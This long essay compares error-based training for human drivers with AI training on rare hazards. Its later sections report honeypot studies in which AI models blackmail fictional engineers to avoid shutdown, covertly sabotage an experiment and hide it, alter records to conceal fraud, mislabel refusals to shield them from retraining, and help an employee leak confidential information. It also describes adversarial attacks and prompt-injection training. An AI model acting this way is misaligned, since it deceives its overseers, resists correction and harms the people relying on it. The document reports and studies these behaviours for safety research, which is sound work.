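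The figure of 0.80 may be too high. It comes from comparing different studies, and the 11 that used unfamiliar tasks were small, averaging about 49 people each, against 127 for the others. Small studies tend to produce more extreme results. When a study tested people on tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese kept only the hardest, where they expected the method to do best. Judging by the sample sizes, the group with similar tasks also includes at least some of the studies that measured performance during training, which would lower that group's average and exaggerate the gap.

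However, researchers assigned people to the methods at random in all but one of the 24 studies, and 11 of the studies were unpublished, so the average does not depend only on results interesting enough to publish. It seems fairly safe to say that error management training helps people learn software, and probably more so when the later tasks are new. It is much less certain that it helps in an emergency, because 21 of the studies taught software or database searching and the other three used decision-making exercises on a computer. None measured how people later did in their jobs or compared the method with no training.

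### Errors in a driving simulator

Ivancic and Hesketh (2000), in *Learning from errors in a driving simulation*, applied this research to driving and measured both skill and confidence. In their first experiment, one group drove a simulated route designed to make them commit errors, while the other drove a route that was not designed to cause errors. Both groups then took driving tests. Some tests resembled situations from the training, and one presented a new kind of situation.

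The drivers who had made errors did significantly better on the tests that resembled their training. They also made better use of coping strategies in the new situation. They finished the training less confident in their driving than the other group. If both effects carried over to the road, failure rates would fall and exposure would probably not rise.

In the second experiment, people learned from a video of another driver, who made errors in one group's video but not in the other's. Watching the errors gave at most a small advantage on tests that resembled the training and none on the new test. It also did not change people's confidence, perhaps because they assumed they would have driven better. Ivancic and Hesketh ran the two experiments separately, so they did not directly compare making errors with watching them.

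This experiment is the best answer to the skid-course evidence, but it is limited. Both groups drove in a simulator, and nobody measured how they later drove on the road. Lower confidence is also not necessarily more accurate, since a driver who used to judge his skill correctly may now underrate it.

The finding about confidence also depends on the comparison group. Park, Allen and Rosenthal, in *Novice Driver Simulation Training Potential for Improving Hazard Perception and Self-Confidence*, studied 316 driver education students at a New Jersey high school. Nine classes practised in a simulator that repeatedly confronted them with possible collisions, while six classes did not. By the end of the semester, the trained students avoided more simulated collisions, but they were also more confident than the untrained students. Both studies can be right, because practice with errors may raise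 confidence compared with no practice, but raise it less than practice without errors.

Park and colleagues also asked about attitudes to speeding. The boys who had trained in the simulator became less tolerant of it, while the untrained boys' attitudes did not change. The trained boys therefore felt more capable but not more entitled to drive fast, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence by itself leads to recklessness. But the pupils were answering a questionnaire and were too young to drive alone, and the simulator's manufacturer ran the study. The trained students had also spent over an hour longer in the simulator used to test them.

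### Courses that show drivers their limits

If people learn best from their own failures, a good course might deliberately let drivers fail and make sure they notice. Insight training is roughly based on this idea, and Gregersen's learners rated themselves lower after half an hour of it. Several European countries have tried something similar on a large scale by requiring licensed drivers to take a second phase of training.

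Austria introduced its version on 1 January 2003. Winkelbauer (2021) reports in *Austria's Multiphase Driving Licence* that new drivers go out twice with an instructor who comments on their driving. Between the drives, they spend a day on a practice track and take part in a group discussion led by a psychologist. The day is meant to avoid overconfidence rather than to perfect their skills.

Crashes fell afterwards. Winkelbauer gives six figures for injury crashes and young men's single-vehicle crashes, all of them falls of between 28% and 35%. The original evaluation, Gatscha and Brandstätter's *Evaluation der zweiten Ausbildungsphase in Österreich* (2007), also found the clearest improvement in men's single-vehicle crashes. These are the crashes a course against overconfidence ought to reduce, and young men are the group that seems to have done worse after skid training in Norway.

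But these are before-and-after figures. Roads, cars and policing may all improve over a few years, so crashes can fall even among drivers who never took the course. As a hypothetical example, suppose novices' crashes fell by 32% while crashes among all drivers fell by 20%. Without the course, we would expect novices to have 80% as many crashes as before. They had 68%, and 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, so the course could explain a reduction of at most 15% from the expected number, rather than 32%. Gatscha and Brandstätter used a statistical model of accidents over time, which can allow for a steady trend but not easily for other changes that affect novices in particular.

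Austria had several measures of that kind, including a probationary licence, a ban on drink-driving and penalty points. Because the course was compulsory, the evaluators could not compare trained drivers with a randomly chosen untrained group under the same rules. Motorcyclists also had to take a version of the course, and their crash record did not improve.

Results from Switzerland, which introduced two-phase training in 2005, were less favourable. *Evaluation of the two-phase (driver) training* confirmed that accidents fell among young novices as a whole. But the improvement among drivers endangering themselves was no larger than random variation could produce, and it was inconsistent across age groups and levels of experience. Surveys showed that the threat of losing the probationary licence had a positive effect, but the evaluators could not show the safety benefit they had hoped for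 from the courses. Some of the Austrian improvement may also have come from the threat of punishment.

An American result is more encouraging. *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2018) reports that researchers took learners on a much harder drive than the usual licence test, with country bends and hazards they could not yet see, then told them and their parents how they had done. Their crash risk after licensing was an estimated 53% lower than that of teenagers who hadn't taken the assessment. This is an association, and 53% is a surprisingly large difference for one drive. Parents who heard about their child's mistakes may also have let the teenager drive less, which would reduce the risk of a crash without making the teenager a better driver.

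Austria's figures and the American assessment make the third view plausible but don't establish it, especially since Finland's course in risk awareness was followed by little or no reduction in crashes.

### What remains after the driving test

*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026), a Dutch study, followed learners for longer than most of this research. It analysed data from 2,372 people who had used driving simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some of them had about four hours of hazard-awareness training, part of which was almost pure errorful learning. In one exercise, a truck at a crossing blocks the learner's view, and the learner edges forward and hits a car hidden behind the truck. The software explains what went wrong, and the learner tries again, this time waiting until the truck has left.

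The trained learners did better under supervision. They needed 39 hours of lessons on the road instead of 43, and 64% passed the driving test at the first attempt, compared with 52% of the untrained learners. The advantage disappeared after they got their licences. In their first year, 10% of the trained drivers and 9% of the untrained ones reported an accident, and the two groups reported almost the same number of traffic violations.

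Kuipers and colleagues' explanation is that a safe driver needs both the skill of spotting hazards, which a course can teach, and the habit of leaving a wide safety margin, which depends more on emotion and motivation. The training improved the drivers' skill, and examiners noticed, but once the drivers were alone, their driving depended mostly on habit.

Another, simpler explanation may be that the trained learners took four fewer hours of lessons. Across the whole sample, people who had taken fewer lessons reported slightly more violations, so some of the training's benefit may have been an earlier licence instead of safer driving. Driving alone also provides little of the feedback that errorful learning needs, because a driver who follows too closely nearly always does so without consequence. In the Dutch data, violations rose from the first year of driving to the most recent one, and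 drivers who thought themselves better than their peers reported more violations.

The study is too small to rule out a useful effect on accidents. The percentages correspond to roughly 12 accidents among 124 trained drivers and 42 among 462 others. Calculated as in the previous section, the 95% interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with the training preventing a third of accidents or increasing them by half. Learners' groups depended on whether their school's simulator offered the training, not on their own choice, but the assignment wasn't random, and some of the untrained group learned in earlier years. Drivers reported their own accidents. Kuipers works for the simulator's manufacturer, which supplied the data and some of the money, though if anything that makes the disappointing result more believable.

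DRIVER, a randomised trial now under way in Pennsylvania, should provide better evidence. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025) describe the plan in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*. They are dividing learners aged 16 and 17 into three groups of 333. One group gets six hours of lessons with a professional instructor, another gets a two-hour online course in anticipating hazards and staying attentive, and the third gets an online course on topics such as vehicle maintenance. An app records how often they brake hard per 100 miles during their first two months with a licence, and continues for another four.

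The trial has no results yet. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Driver Education Research Study*, it was still recruiting in April 2026, and its organisers expect to finish in December 2027. The trial measures hard braking instead of crashes because crashes are too rare to serve as an outcome in a trial of this size. Hard braking is reported per mile, which doesn't capture changes in how far the teenagers drive, but the app records that distance too. Neither of the two main outcomes, hard braking and passing the licence test, measures confidence, so the trial may show whether hazard training works without showing whether overconfidence affected the result.

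### Which errors help

The case for learning from errors is strongest when people make the errors themselves. Ivancic and Hesketh's video had little effect, but other people's mistakes can sometimes help. Keith and Frese describe a study by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters read accounts of real incidents. Those who read about a commander's mistakes later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who read success stories. Reading about errors may be enough to teach people what to look for, but there is less reason to think it makes them doubt their own ability, which is what matters for overconfidence. Simulators let people make their own errors without getting hurt, and AI systems can fail in simulation in much the same way.

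Learners also have to find out that they were wrong, preferably soon. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, found that a failed guess helped people remember the answer if they saw it immediately, but generally not if they saw it later. Delay is not always harmful. Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, found that people corrected their confident errors just as readily after delayed feedback. Beginners must also be able to understand the feedback. In one of the studies that Keith and Frese pooled, people who received guidance while learning to search a database did much better than those left to make errors. The database always returned some records, and a novice could hardly tell whether they were the right ones. A similar study found the opposite, so this condition is plausible but not proven.

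Practice should vary as well. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three movements. Those who practised one movement at a time did better during practice, but those who practised all three in random order did better afterwards. Repeating a single manoeuvre makes learners look and feel competent, partly because they always know what is coming. Drivers on an icy road don't know what is coming, and half an hour of the same swerve on a skid track gives them little practice at recognising when to use it.

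Finally, the way a course ends can affect how people judge their own skill. In *On the way to pole position*, de Groot and de Winter randomly divided 45 students into three groups and had them practise in a racing simulator with low, normal or high tyre grip. The low-grip group had the hardest practice and made the most errors, and the researchers expected it to become the fastest. When everyone then drove with normal grip, the low-grip students were slower than the high-grip students, but they were more confident than either of the other groups that they had beaten the average. The car had suddenly become easier for them to drive, and they may have mistaken this for skill.

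Those drivers overestimated their speed, however, and still kept well within the car's limits. On the first lap with normal grip, 20% of them hit the wall, left the track or slowed almost to a stop, compared with 73% of the group that had practised with high grip. Such caution is a poor result for a racing driver, but a road-safety instructor might be quite happy with it. Trainers who want to avoid a false sense of mastery could put the hardest exercise last, so that learners leave with a recent failure in mind. Nobody has yet shown that drivers who finish a course this way have fewer crashes.

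## How AI systems are trained on rare hazards, and what they gain

Two common explanations for the failure of skid courses are that drivers practise too little and that they forget what they learned, but neither fits software well. Gregersen's learners had half an hour in a skid car, whereas Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained a simulated car for up to a million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 28 hours of driving across more than 10,000 short traffic scenes. Once training ends, the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed, so it doesn't lose the skill over time as a driver might.

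### Why ordinary data are not enough

Suppose a hazard occurs once in a million cases, so a developer who records 30 million cases will have about 30 examples of it. Developers usually train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower its average loss, a score for how wrong its answers are. If the model's loss is 10 whenever it mishandles the hazard, learning to handle it perfectly would lower the average by 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001. Lowering the loss on ordinary cases from 0.10000 to 0.09999 would improve the average by as much. Training also uses small batches, and with 1,000 cases in each, about 999 batches out of 1,000 would not contain the hazard. But a fleet of cars that meets a million cases a day would encounter it about once a day.

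Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, call this the "curse of rarity", a phrase from earlier work on driverless cars. Sometimes the data contain no examples at all. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model for Waymo using about 60 days of continuous human driving, which included no collisions.

The simplest way to train a model on rare hazards is oversampling, which means showing it those cases more often than they occur. This works poorly when there are very few recorded cases. For 30 recorded hazards to make up a tenth of 30 million training examples, each would have to appear 100,000 times, and the model might memorise those 30 cases without learning what they have in common. Developers therefore put most of their effort into finding or inventing new examples.

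### Searching for failures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective of adversarial training in mathematical form. They worked with image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The objective is

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as brightening or darkening each pixel by up to a fixed amount. L is the loss and E is the average over all images. The inner max finds the allowed change that makes the model most wrong about each image. The outer min finds parameters that keep the loss low even after that change.

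The formula uses the worst change instead of an average one because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose one allowed change in 1,000 makes the classifier mistake a 3 for an 8. Random sampling would find that change about once in 1,000 tries. A good search finds it every time the image comes up in training, so the classifier trains regularly on a rare failure.

Mądry and colleagues search using projected gradient descent. They start with a randomly altered copy of the image and calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. They then move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes the image outside S, they move it back to the nearest image in S, and they repeat these steps until the loss stops rising. For the outer update, they train the model as usual on the altered image with its original label, adjusting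 the parameters to lower the loss. For the next batch, they start the search again against the updated model.

The search may miss the most damaging change to an image. But when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, it ended at very similar losses every time, so much worse changes, if they exist, are hard to find with this kind of search. Under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, their best models still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs correctly. An accuracy of 46% is low for practical use, but similar attacks fool ordinary classifiers most of the time. The models also had to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

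The same objective describes training an AI agent that reads email, where x is a message and S is everything an outsider might write into it. Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps as brightness can, so developers often have another model write the attacks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Red writes prompt injections, and training GPT-5.6 on them was the outer update.

### Inventing dangerous traffic

For driving, Mei and colleagues write the objective with a reward in place of a loss, which swaps the max and the min:

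max_θ min_ψ E[ J(π_θ, φ′) ]

The driving model controls the car's steering and acceleration. A second program, the generator, turns recorded traffic scenes into dangerous ones. The total reward is high if the car completes its route and low if it crashes. The generator searches for scenes in which the driving model earns a low reward, and the driving model learns to earn a higher one in them.

Many generators of dangerous driving scenes alter the path of a car already in a recording so that it threatens the car in training. This fails if no other car is close enough. Kim and Choi instead start with the crash and work backwards. Their program looks for the moment in a recorded scene when the speeds of nearby traffic are hardest to predict. It then places a new car in contact with the one in training, at a spot where a car could plausibly have been in real traffic. A model trained on recorded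 traffic fills in, step by step, how the new car got there. The car in training will crash if it keeps to its recorded path, so it has to learn to do something else. The program could create a crash from 74% of recorded scenes, compared with about 9% for each of two methods that alter the paths of existing cars.

A generator designed only to cause crashes will produce some that no driver could avoid, such as another car swerving straight into the side of the car being trained. In such a scene, the car being trained gets the same bad reward whatever it does, so it cannot learn which action is better. Mei and colleagues warn that training on these scenes can also make a car over-cautious everywhere else.

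To prevent this, they had an expert program drive through the generated scenes and trained the generator to favor scenes the expert could handle. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, and the solvable share rose from about 96% to 99.9%. The scenes stayed just as tight, with cars coming within about 0.58 seconds of a collision on average. But the expert program had exact information about where every other car was about to go, so some "solvable" scenes may still be impossible for a driver who has to predict those movements.

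Mei and colleagues also match the scenes to the car's current ability. At regular intervals, another model predicts the car's chance of success in each scene, and the training program picks scenes in proportion to the car's predicted chance of failure. A scene with a predicted success rate of 20% gets a weight of 0.8 and one with 90% gets 0.1, so the car meets the first scene eight times as often. As the car improves, the scenes it has mastered come up less often.

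### Learning from the system's own errors

Developers can also record an expert and train a model to copy them, which is called imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this tends to go wrong. A skilled driver stays close to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded example shows the view from there. Eventually the model makes a small error and drifts to the right, where it has hardly any examples of what to do. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it somewhere even less familiar.

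Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert gets into. Ross and colleagues cite a proof that the copy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this is 100² × 0.001 = 10, the equivalent of ten completely bad steps per run. T is squared because a longer task gives the copy more chances to make its first error and leaves more steps for that error to affect. If the copy never recovered from its first error, it would have just under a 10% chance of going wrong during the 100 steps, and when it did, it would be lost for about half the run. That averages about five bad steps per run, so the figure of 10 is only about twice what a plausible bad case would produce.

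The outlook is much better if the copy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it gets itself into. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

Without u, this limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundred times lower than before. The recovery factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovering adds five bad steps, u is 5 and the limit is 0.5. If the error sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. Learning from one's own errors therefore helps most when recovery is possible.

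To get a low error rate in the copy's own situations, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first copy on the recording.
2. The copy performs the task, and the developers record every situation it gets into, including those that follow its errors.
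3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and finally keep the copy that performs best.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates refer to different situations. A model will probably err more often when it has to cope with its own mistakes as well as normal driving. But even if its error rate were ten times as high, at 1%, the second limit would be 1, still a tenth of the first, before multiplying by the recovery factor.

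Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering. Programs trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never did after 15. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A program trained only to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free. Programs trained with DAgger got stuck too, but they were then shown what the expert would do in that position and learned to escape.

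Like the error training that helps people, DAgger lets learners make their own errors and gives them feedback on the situations that result. The copy trained only on perfect laps is much like someone following step-by-step instructions that prevent mistakes.

The reasons for the benefit seem to differ, though. People in error management training mostly have to find the solution themselves, whereas DAgger supplies the right answer every time. DAgger works because it adds situations that the model will actually meet to the training data. The human research therefore gives little reason to expect DAgger to also make a model less overconfident or better at unfamiliar tasks. Ross and colleagues' mathematical guarantee applies to the task the model practised and does not involve confidence.

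### Adding errors to a good driver's record

Letting a partly trained system make mistakes in real traffic would be dangerous, so developers of driverless vehicles have often created artificial examples of those mistakes instead. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes an early example, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, and it then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. He hoped to train later versions on real driving, but warned that the network would need examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of good driving.

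*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van back on course. While a person drove, the computer made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be off course. It paired each copy with the steering that would bring the van back. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau gives no figures for the same training without the altered images, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. He had moved away from simulated roads partly because, as he writes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a network trained on gentle bends had trouble with sharp ones.

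Pomerleau's network could also have forgotten what it had learned about curves if it had trained on the nearly identical images from a long straight road, so he kept a varied store of 200 examples and replaced only some of them at a time. A model's skill can therefore fade during training, unlike a driver's, which fades between one skid and the next. DAgger avoids this forgetting by keeping all its earlier data.

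Almost 30 years later, Bansal and colleagues used the same idea in ChauffeurNet and measured its effect. In some of their recordings, they moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and then fitted a smooth path back to where the human driver had gone. Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road, so the researchers added penalties for both to teach the model to avoid them. They also gave the invented examples a tenth of the weight of real ones to keep the model from picking up a habit of swerving.

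To find out what each part contributed, the researchers built five versions of the model and compared them in simulation, using 20 variations of each situation. In one test, the car started off-centre and at the wrong angle as it approached a bend. In another, it had to get past a parked car.

| Version | Recovered its lane | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the human driver | Never | About half the time |
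| Adds invented errors | At least half the time | About half the time |
| Also adds penalties | At least half the time | About half the time |
| Also gives copying half the weight | Always | About half the time |
| Instead ignores copying in half the examples | Always | 10% |

Adding the invented errors to training took the model from never recovering to often recovering. They were not enough in the parked car case, even with penalties for collisions. A model that copies a path leading into another car is partly learning to crash, which works against the penalty. The last version did much better, apparently because in half its examples it learned from the penalties without copying anything.

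With only 20 variations per test, a difference of one or two crashes means little, but going from no recoveries to 20 is clear enough. Even the best version twice grazed the edge of the road when it tried too aggressively to pass a slow car.

A standard test on ordinary driving would not have shown the improvement. On 10,000 recorded examples of expert driving, the model trained only to copy human drivers predicted the human's path more accurately than the best version did, but it drove far worse once it controlled the car.

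### How much crash rates fall

Three recent papers compare cars trained on recorded traffic with cars trained on invented dangers. All three use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings of real traffic, and test the cars in a simulator on scenes not used in training. Besides the work of Kim and Choi and of Mei and colleagues, *Adv-BMT* (2025) describes an earlier method that also works backwards from a crash but places the new car at random.

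| Source | Training scenes | Crashes in dangerous scenes | Crashes in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Choi | Recorded only | 32% | 17% |
| Kim and Choi | Invented crashes | 22% | 15% |
| Mei and colleagues | Recorded only | 40% | 19% |
| Mei and colleagues | Unrestricted attacks | 36% | 16% |
| Mei and colleagues | Mostly solvable attacks | 33% | 15% |
| Mei and colleagues | The same, matched to the car's ability | 31% | 12% |
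| *Adv-BMT* | Recorded only | 30% | 14% |
| *Adv-BMT* | Recorded and invented crashes | 25% | 11% |

In all three papers, training on invented dangers reduced crashes in dangerous scenes without increasing them in ordinary ones. The training does not seem to have made the cars over-cautious. A car that braked whenever it was in doubt would complete fewer routes, but Kim and Choi's car completed 41% of routes instead of 30% in dangerous scenes, and 73% instead of 68% in ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues' car also improved, by about six percentage points in both.

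Kim and Choi have the most convincing test, because their dangerous scenes are real recordings that a separate method had ranked among the riskiest fifth. A car trained and tested on scenes from the same generator might only learn patterns specific to that generator. Kim and Choi's best car trained on five versions of each invented crash, but with only one version of each, the crash rate was still 24%, so most of the gain came from the kind of scene rather than the extra variety.

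The gains in ordinary scenes are less certain. The drop Kim and Choi found, from 17% to 15%, is hardly larger than the variation between training runs. Mei and colleagues found a bigger drop, but in only 98 scenes, so it amounts to about seven fewer crashes per pass through the set.

Badly made scenes can also do harm. When Kim and Choi trained a car with the Adv-BMT method, its crash rate rose from 32% to 38% in the risky recordings and from 17% to 20% in ordinary traffic, the opposite of what *Adv-BMT* reports. They found that 62% of the cars the method inserted crossed the edge of the road, compared with 10% for their own method, so the car may have been learning to avoid things that real drivers seldom do. However, the two papers used different tests, and researchers tend to take more care with their own method than with a rival's. It is hard to know which result to believe until someone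 without a competing method repeats the comparison.

Even the best of these cars crashed in more than one in ten ordinary scenes, each about nine seconds long, so they are research models that no company could put on the road. Crashes are probably easier to prevent in a car that has so many, so a commercial system might gain less from this training. The invented dangers also all come from other vehicles, so the results don't show how the cars would handle, for example, a child running into the road.

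Still, for hazards like those in training, the evidence that competence improves is better than any from the skid courses. The break-even formula shows how much extra exposure these improvements could offset. In the dangerous scenes, the old crash rate divided by the new one is 1.20 for *Adv-BMT*, 1.29 for Mei and colleagues and 1.45 for Kim and Choi. If a developer responded to any of these results by sending the car into 50% more such scenes, the car would crash more often in total than before the training.

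## Whether the training carries over to new hazards

The first of the five disputed points is transfer, which can be near or far. Near transfer means handling new cases of a hazard the AI system has practised. A model that has learned not to commit blackmail in one scenario shows near transfer if it also refrains when the names and secrets are different. Far transfer means handling another kind of hazard, where the danger looks different or calls for a different response. A model that has only practised refraining from blackmail would show far transfer if it also refused to help a company founder hide a payment from investors.

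If training gives a system only a set of answers, its failure rate will fall for the hazards it practised but stay much the same for new ones. If training builds a general ability, the failure rate will fall for both. The system will do well on practised hazards in either case, so a test made up only of those hazards won't show which outcome occurred.

### Examples with and without reasons

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that its Claude models, like those of its competitors, sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. It found this with honeypot tests, which are constructed scenarios that give an AI system an opportunity to misbehave.

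Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehavior in honeypot tests to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests had the model working alone with tools. They suspect that in these unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

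Researchers first tried training on the hazard itself. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average misbehaviour rate across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. This is a poor result even for near transfer, since every training example showed the model declining a very similar temptation.

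The researchers then improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained only on the scenarios and the better answers. These answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, where the earlier ones might have ignored it. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

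The third dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It contained no honeypots. In one conversation, the person in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, suggests giving the software more freedom where its actions are easy to reverse, and recommends involving operations staff and executives in the decision.

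| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Declining honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining honeypots, with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice dataset also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Its training conversations were about other people's decisions, but it behaved better when it had to act itself, in a substantially different role and setting.

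Two other methods also transferred. One trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The other added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises. This improved results on the honeypot tests by a small but significant amount, even though the model never needed the tools.

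### How far the lesson travelled

The two datasets also differed in quality, so the comparison does not by itself show that training on a different situation works better than training on the hazard itself. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice dataset to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Claude did not rewrite the honeypot answers in the same way, so part of the 28-fold saving may come from better answers rather than from the change of situation.

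The advice data were also closer to the tests than they look. To generate them, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. They then compared many datasets on the same three honeypot tests. The form of the tests was new to the trained model, but the researchers knew which failure they wanted to prevent. The results are good evidence that a lesson can carry over from advice to action, but weaker evidence that it would help with a failure nobody had thought of.

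These experiments also don't support errorful learning in particular, because in most of them the model imitated good answers. Error management training also helped people most on unfamiliar tasks, but those learners made their own mistakes. The benefit in these experiments seems to come from the explanations.

Kutasov and colleagues warn against training directly on a test that is meant to represent a much broader problem. Honeypot results are useful because they give some indication of how a model behaves in untested situations. After training on near-copies of the honeypots, a low score may reflect only those copies. Similarly, a learner driver who practises only the examiner's route can pass without being any safer on other roads. In their experiments, honeypot training lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, so it made the remaining problem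 harder to find.

By the break-even formula, if the failure rate for the hazards used in training falls from 22% to 1%, a developer can increase the model's exposure to them 22-fold before total failures from them rise. But if the failure rate for other hazards has not changed, any increase in exposure to those means more failures.

Anthropic's released models seem to fit the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, none of which trained on them. Other differences between the models could explain this result. The Opus models are a different line from Sonnet, and between these releases Anthropic also changed its safety data and the exercises and rewards it used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries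 out answers and earns rewards for good ones. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, because each version started from the same model.

### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic has used these methods on all its main models since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original honeypots. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other ways leading models might misbehave. They invented workplaces, had an automated auditor play the people in them, and found four kinds of failure.

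In the first scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in a fictional research project. It replaced a data file with zeros and then posted a summary that made the run look routine. In the second, a founder closing his company asked for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself, and several models altered the records.

The third failure occurred when models graded other models. The grader had to say whether a model had followed its operator's instructions, and in every case the model had refused, for example because the task involved mass surveillance. The researchers told the grader that they would use a "non-compliant" label to train future models out of such refusals. Claude models often gave the false label "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74% of cases, but in only 3% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" would discourage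 refusals.

In the fourth scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was publishing a misleading safety result. When it could not email outsiders, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a public question. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to score such coaching automatically, so they counted how often models themselves leaked confidential information.

| Failure | Highest rate among Claude models | A model from another company |
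|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | None in 20 runs of each | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 |
| Altering records to hide fraud | Opus 4.6, 8 of 20 | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 |
| False labels | Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 | Kimi K2.6, 14% of 90 |
| Leaking information | Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | GPT-5.4, 1 of 20 |

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, adjusting some scenarios until they found one, so these rates don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They also searched more with some models than with others. For the labelling experiment, they chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, which makes the comparison between companies unfair. A search like this can show that a type of failure exists, but a low rate may only mean that the researchers didn't try a scenario that triggers it.

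No Claude model covertly sabotaged the experiment, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly without permission in 13 of 20 runs. Opus 4.8 altered the fraud records only once. The false labels look more like a lesson taken too far, since the graders were protecting refusals they considered right. Training on ethical reasons may have encouraged this, but the study can't show whether it did, because every Claude model it included had that training. At the least, the results show that a model scoring zero on the old honeypots can still fail in a new kind of situation.

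### Go programs and variations on one attack

Older research on the board game Go shows that a system can fail even at near transfer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a simple way to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker lets the program form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because the program fails to detect the threat to it. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several of the best programs.

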